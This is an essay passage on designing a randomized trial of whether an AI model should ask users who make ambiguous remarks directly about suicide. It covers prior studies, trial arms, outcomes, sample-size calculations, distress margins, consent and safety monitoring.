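The most reliable way to learn whether an assistant should ask people like the sleepless user about suicide is to ask some of them, not others, and compare what happens. Such a trial would test whether, after an ambiguous remark, a direct question does more good than a statement of concern with a helpline number. Simulations can't settle this. In November 2026, Varadarajan and colleagues knew of no evidence that chatbot evaluations predict what happens to real users at high risk. Clinical trials of chatbots don't settle it either, because they tend to use specialised products and exclude people in acute danger.

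### What researchers have tested so far

No completed or registered trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asks about suicide or one that doesn't. The closest study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), examined a mental health chatbot called Sona. The researchers instructed Sona to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs appeared together, such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden and social withdrawal. Staff tried to contact anyone who reported suicidal thoughts to Sona or on a questionnaire. Over a month, 172 of the 650 adults who used this version triggered an alert, and staff reached 73 of them.

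The main results cover how common suicidal thoughts were and how quickly staff responded, so they can't show whether Sona's question helped. Of the people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again a month later, 54% no longer reported any. There was no control group, so this change could be regression to the mean.

The Koko trial, which tested a way to get more people to use crisis services, is a better model for the design. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions of Koko when they signed up. The versions were identical until a classifier, with human reviewers for uncertain cases, flagged a post as a possible crisis, which happened to 1,580 people. But in both groups, the software asked people who reported a serious problem about suicidal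 thoughts, plans and past attempts, so the trial tested only what came after those questions.

The registered trials mostly test help for people already known to be at risk. Syfrah (2026) lists one that compares automated safety-planning texts with texts about crisis services in 60 young adults. Over four weeks, it measures the frequency and severity of their suicidal thoughts and the frequency of suicidal behaviour. A trial listed by TrialX aims to enrol 720 patients at clinics on a US army base and measures whether a therapy app makes suicidal thoughts less severe. FindATrial's *Evaluating a suicide prevention app in emergency departments* describes a comparison of an app with standard care in 670 patients. Decentrialz's *HIV Suicide Prevention With AI-DBT* describes a pilot in which an AI agent teaches therapy skills to 50 older adults with HIV.

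*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in France to compare contact from a professional over social media with a set of resources. A trial of an AI assistant would need a similar comparison, but with the assistant making the contact instead of a human.

### Two replies to the same remark

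A trial could compare two responses to remarks like the sleepless user's. In the concern arm, the assistant would write the email, say that the remark worried it, and give a helpline number. In the question arm, it would do the same and also ask, "Have you been thinking about ending your life?" Users in either arm who then disclosed suicidal thoughts would get the same prepared response, so the question would be the only planned difference.

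Researchers would need to take steps to keep the arms distinct. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, chatbots given no instructions both asked about the user's safety and suggested outside help in 72.6% of their first replies to a simulated disclosure. An assistant in the concern arm might do the same, so researchers would need to tell it not to and check a sample of its replies. Versions of the same chatbot also differed, so researchers should introduce any new model in both arms on the same day.

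A classifier would pick out the ambiguous remarks before the assistant replied, using the same rule in both arms. It would leave out obvious jokes, and also explicit statements, because someone who writes "I want to die" should get a full response at once.

Researchers should randomize users rather than conversations. If the assistant asked someone about suicidal thoughts on Monday and gave them only a helpline number on Thursday, researchers couldn't tell which had affected them by Friday. Each user would stay in one arm and enter the analysis at their first ambiguous remark. Selecting people by later remarks would bias the comparison, because those who disliked the question might stop making such remarks.

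The analysis also has to include everyone who made a qualifying remark, suicidal or not. Researchers couldn't compare only the suicidal users, because they wouldn't know who was suicidal in the concern arm, where the assistant never asked. People's own accounts wouldn't reliably identify them either. On Koko, about a third of the people flagged said they weren't in crisis themselves. Some had probably denied a real crisis, since 40.7% of those who called the flag a mistake and answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service.

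### What to measure

The outcomes below run from the easiest to observe to the most important.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The conversation | People say yes more often when someone asks, whether or not it helps them |
| Helpline contact | A separate text keyword for each arm | Most people who seek help go elsewhere |
| Contact with any person | A survey after a week | People may misremember or say what sounds good |
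| Distress and suicidal thoughts | Surveys the next day and after a month | The people doing worst may not reply |
| Suicide attempts | Hospital records | Many attempts never lead to medical care |
| Deaths by suicide | Death registers | Deaths are too rare for most trials to compare |

Counting clicks on a helpline link is a poor substitute for counting calls, though a company could do it easily. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) describe advertising a US helpline to people who searched for suicide-related terms. The advertisement appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks, which led to 101 calls. In a second study, the team also counted spending more than two minutes on a support website as a success, although someone can do that without getting any help.

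A drop in clicks can be equally hard to interpret. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared advertisements that mentioned suicide with similar ones that didn't. When a search suggested distress but not suicide, people clicked on 2.77% of the explicit advertisements and 5.11% of the others. The word "suicide" may have put off some suicidal people, but other searchers were probably just lonely or in debt and correctly decided that the advertisement wasn't for them. When a search stated suicidal thoughts, the explicit advertisements were followed by more use of the support site (2.13% compared with 1.10%). The comparison is weak because the two sets ran five months apart, without randomization, but it is still a good reason to report a trial's results separately for faint and strong hints of suicidal thoughts.

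Even an exact count of helpline calls would miss most of the help people get. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, 17.5% of those who sought help in a crisis contacted 988, while 53.2% went to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends. A first trial should therefore use contact with any person as its main outcome. The survey could include the question "In the past week, have you talked to anyone about how you've been feeling?"

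The weakness of surveys is that many people don't answer. Among people who answered the follow-up in the Koko trial, 48.9% of those who got the extra help said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the controls. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used one, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. The result still holds, but the gap shrinks from 9.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

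The survey results would be less reliable if the question itself affected who replied. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each arm feel worse the next day, and 40% of people normally answer the survey. If only 30% of those who feel worse in the question arm answer, 15.8% of that arm's replies will report feeling worse, compared with 20% in the concern arm, so the question will seem to have helped when it made no difference.

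People who stop using the assistant create a similar problem, because they may have taken offence or may have left to call someone for support. Continued use is also hard to interpret. More than half of the people Sona's staff never reached kept talking to the chatbot, but Glasner and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't establish that they were safe.

The question could also change how people answer later questions about suicide. Some people may learn that it is safe to say yes, and others may become guarded. The two arms could then report different rates of suicidal thoughts even if the true rates were equal. An anonymous survey run by a university would reduce this problem but not remove it. The survey itself asks the concern arm about suicide, so each person should get those items only once. Otherwise, later surveys would compare two groups that had both already been asked about suicide.

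Medical records avoid the problem of unanswered surveys, but they can miss a lot. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes a randomized trial of alerts that prompted neurologists to ask about suicide. Doctors assessed the patient's risk after 42% of pop-up alerts, compared with 4% when the warning only appeared in the chart. Over the next 30 days, the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone. This was probably due to gaps in the records as well as good luck. In an earlier test of the same system, one in 23 of the people it flagged later reported suicidal thoughts, though perhaps over a longer period.

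### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 0.50% of people in the concern arm have a suicide attempt in their medical records within a year, and that the question would reduce this to 0.45%. The number of people needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.0050 and p₂ is 0.0045. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 297,000 people per arm, or 594,000 in total, which is more than 800 times as many as the army base trial hopes to enrol.

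The next table applies the formula to other outcomes. The rates are illustrative, except for the first rate for deaths, which is the US suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 people a year given by Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

| Outcome | Concern arm | Question arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted a helpline within a week | 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| Talked to anyone within a week | 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
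| Had suicidal thoughts a month later | 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| Attempted suicide within a year | 0.50% | 0.45% | 297,000 |
| Died by suicide within a year | 0.0142% | 0.0128% | about 11 million |

These figures include only people whose outcomes are measured. If only 40% of participants answered a survey, a trial would need to enroll two and a half times as many people.

A large assistant has enough users for the trials in every row but the last. In the earlier example, 5,000 of every million users hint at suicidal thoughts in a week, whether or not they actually have such thoughts. For an assistant with 900 million weekly users, that is 4.5 million people, so the trial measuring suicide attempts could recruit enough people for both arms in about a day. If only 1% of users had agreed to take part, recruitment would take about three months.

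But a 10% fall in attempts is probably too optimistic. Suppose, as before, that half of suicidal users say yes and half of those accept help. If the help prevents a fifth of their attempts, as ED-SAFE's third phase suggests, asking would prevent about 5% of attempts. Even that assumes nobody in the concern arm gets help. Detecting a 5% fall would take about 1.2 million people per arm. A trial could be smaller if attempts were more common among people who hint. With a base rate of 2%, detecting a 10% fall would take about 73,000 people per arm.

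A realistic first trial would enrol perhaps 20,000 people per arm and measure contact with others, distress and suicidal thoughts. Its results could justify a much larger trial, which would still be needed to measure the effect on suicide attempts.

### How much extra distress is too much

The first trial would also have to show that the question doesn't upset too many people. This requires a non-inferiority test, the standard O'Halloran used to judge Crawford's trial. The question passes only if the whole confidence interval for the extra distress lies below a margin the researchers set in advance.

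Suppose 20% of people in the concern arm feel worse the next day, and the margin is two percentage points. With about 6,300 people per arm, the confidence interval extends roughly 1.4 points either side of the estimate. If the question arm were half a point worse, the interval would run from 0.9 points better to 1.9 points worse, and the question would pass. If it were one point worse, the interval would reach 2.4 points worse and the question would fail, even though the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. A one-point margin would require about 25,000 people per arm.

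Choosing the margin is a moral judgment as much as a statistical one. A margin of two percentage points would allow up to 20 more people per 1,000 to feel worse the next day. If the question also led another 20 per 1,000 to talk to someone, that harm might be acceptable if it meant a bad evening, but not if it meant weeks of distress. The researchers should ask people who have been suicidal and people who never have whether they would accept this tradeoff, since most people who get the question will never have been suicidal. They should also set a separate, tighter margin for severe reactions.

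Carelessly run trials are also more likely to pass a non-inferiority test. If the assistant fails to ask half the people in the question arm, for example, the arms become more alike. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis using only conversations in which the assistant followed the protocol, and be suspicious if the two analyses disagree.

### Whether it is ethical to leave the question out

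Doctors normally consider it ethical to randomize patients when experts don't know which treatment is better. Experts don't know how best to respond to ambiguous remarks, since VERA-MH and Goel's protocol give opposite advice about the sleepless user. The concern arm also resembles what many users already get, though it may not work. Insel points out in *Chatbot Safety* that showing people a crisis line has become the standard safe response with little evidence that it is effective.

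The uncertainty doesn't cover explicit disclosures, so if someone in the concern arm later wrote that they wanted to die, the assistant would have to respond fully, including by asking about immediate danger. The researchers would still count that person in the concern arm.

A company that changes its assistant's behaviour for all users at once is also experimenting on them, but it learns much less than it would from a randomised trial. Anthropic has changed its instructions on this point for Claude Opus 5. If it had introduced the change for a random half of users first and followed both groups, it might have learned whether the change helped.

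### Consent, minors and a safety board

Researchers can't ask for consent right after the remark, because that would reveal that the remark had caused concern. Onie and colleagues got a waiver of consent to send people who clicked on their advertisements to different web pages. Their ethics committee didn't consider the study a clinical trial because it measured no health outcomes. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a trial that measures distress and suicidal thoughts.

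It would be better to invite users weeks in advance. The invitation could say, "We're studying how the assistant should reply when someone seems upset. The replies you get may differ from other people's, and we may send you a short survey about your mood, including thoughts of suicide." It should appear on its own page, because some Sona users were surprised when a clinician called, even though they remembered reading that this might happen, and one asked for a warning separate from the terms of service. People who accept the invitation may trust the company more than others do, so the question could annoy the average user more than it annoys people in the trial.

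The first trial should enrol only adults, because requiring a parent's consent would exclude many of the teenagers who most want to hide their thoughts from their parents. But permanently excluding teenagers would leave developers guessing about the age group with the highest rates of suicidal thoughts. Randomized studies with suicidal teenagers are possible. In *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, Allan, Khazem and colleagues randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three brief interventions, including one delivered by chat.

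A safety monitoring board independent of the company should see each arm's results during the trial and have the power to stop it. The trial could start with a few hundred people and staff on call for both arms. The board would then decide whether to enrol more people without on-call staff. According to Crisis Now, the therapy chatbot Therabot already has this kind of support, with a button for crisis services and a staff member who calls or texts while the user can keep talking to the chatbot.

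The researchers should write the board's stopping rules in advance, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the board looked at the data five times and stopped whenever a difference passed the usual 5% test, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial comparing two identical replies. The board should require very strong evidence to stop early for benefit, and weaker evidence to stop for harm.

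Even then, among 594,000 people followed for a year, about 84 would die by suicide at the ordinary US rate, even if the assistant did nothing to raise the risk. A split of 36 deaths in one arm and 48 in the other could easily happen by chance. The board should review every death it learns of, but a trial of this size would be impossible if it had to stop at the first one. Companies may find this the hardest part to accept, because a newspaper could truthfully report that dozens of people had died during their experiment.

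### Finding out about attempts

An assistant sees only what people type, so it won't learn of most suicide attempts. To count them, researchers would have to link users' accounts to hospital records and death registers. This shouldn't give the company anyone's diagnoses or hospitals anyone's conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a workshop whose participants wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data. In a trial, the company could tell such a body who the consenting users are and which trial group each is in. The body could then match those users to their health records and publish only totals.

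National registers would make the matching much easier, as they did for the Stockholm study. But Sweden has only about 10.6 million people, and a trial with 594,000 participants would need about one in 18 of them, so several countries would have to take part.

Linked records also have a bias. If asking about suicidal thoughts leads more people to seek care, hospitals may record attempts that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Asking could then appear to increase attempts even if it prevented some. Counts of deaths are much less prone to this bias, but even a trial of this size would be too small to compare them reliably.

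### Cheaper ways to learn

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the new behaviour, but starting on randomly chosen dates, as in the primary care practices in Washington State. A company could turn on the question for another tenth of its assistant's users each week, and in the fifth week compare the half who might be asked with the half who wouldn't be yet. This is easier to defend to people who object to withholding the question. It can measure distress the next day or contact within a week, but not attempts over a year, because by the tenth week no comparison group is left.

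A company could also compare users on either side of its classifier's cutoff. If the assistant asks about suicidal thoughts whenever the risk score reaches 0.60, users who score 0.59 and 0.61 should be very similar, but only those at 0.61 get the question. A sudden jump in distress or help-seeking at 0.60 would probably be due to the question. This works only if nothing else changes at that score. If the helpline banner also appeared at 0.60, the company could not separate its effect from the question's. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, and could miss a large benefit for those with much higher scores.

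The cheapest study would survey people who answered no when the assistant asked about suicidal thoughts. A company could ask a random sample of them how the question felt and whether they have since held back things they would otherwise have written. For comparison, it could ask similar users who never got the assistant's question whether they have held things back. Some of those who said no will have been hiding suicidal thoughts, and the most annoyed may ignore the survey. Even so, with 2,000 replies the company could estimate the share who became guarded to within about two percentage points, a much better estimate than the 30% guessed earlier.
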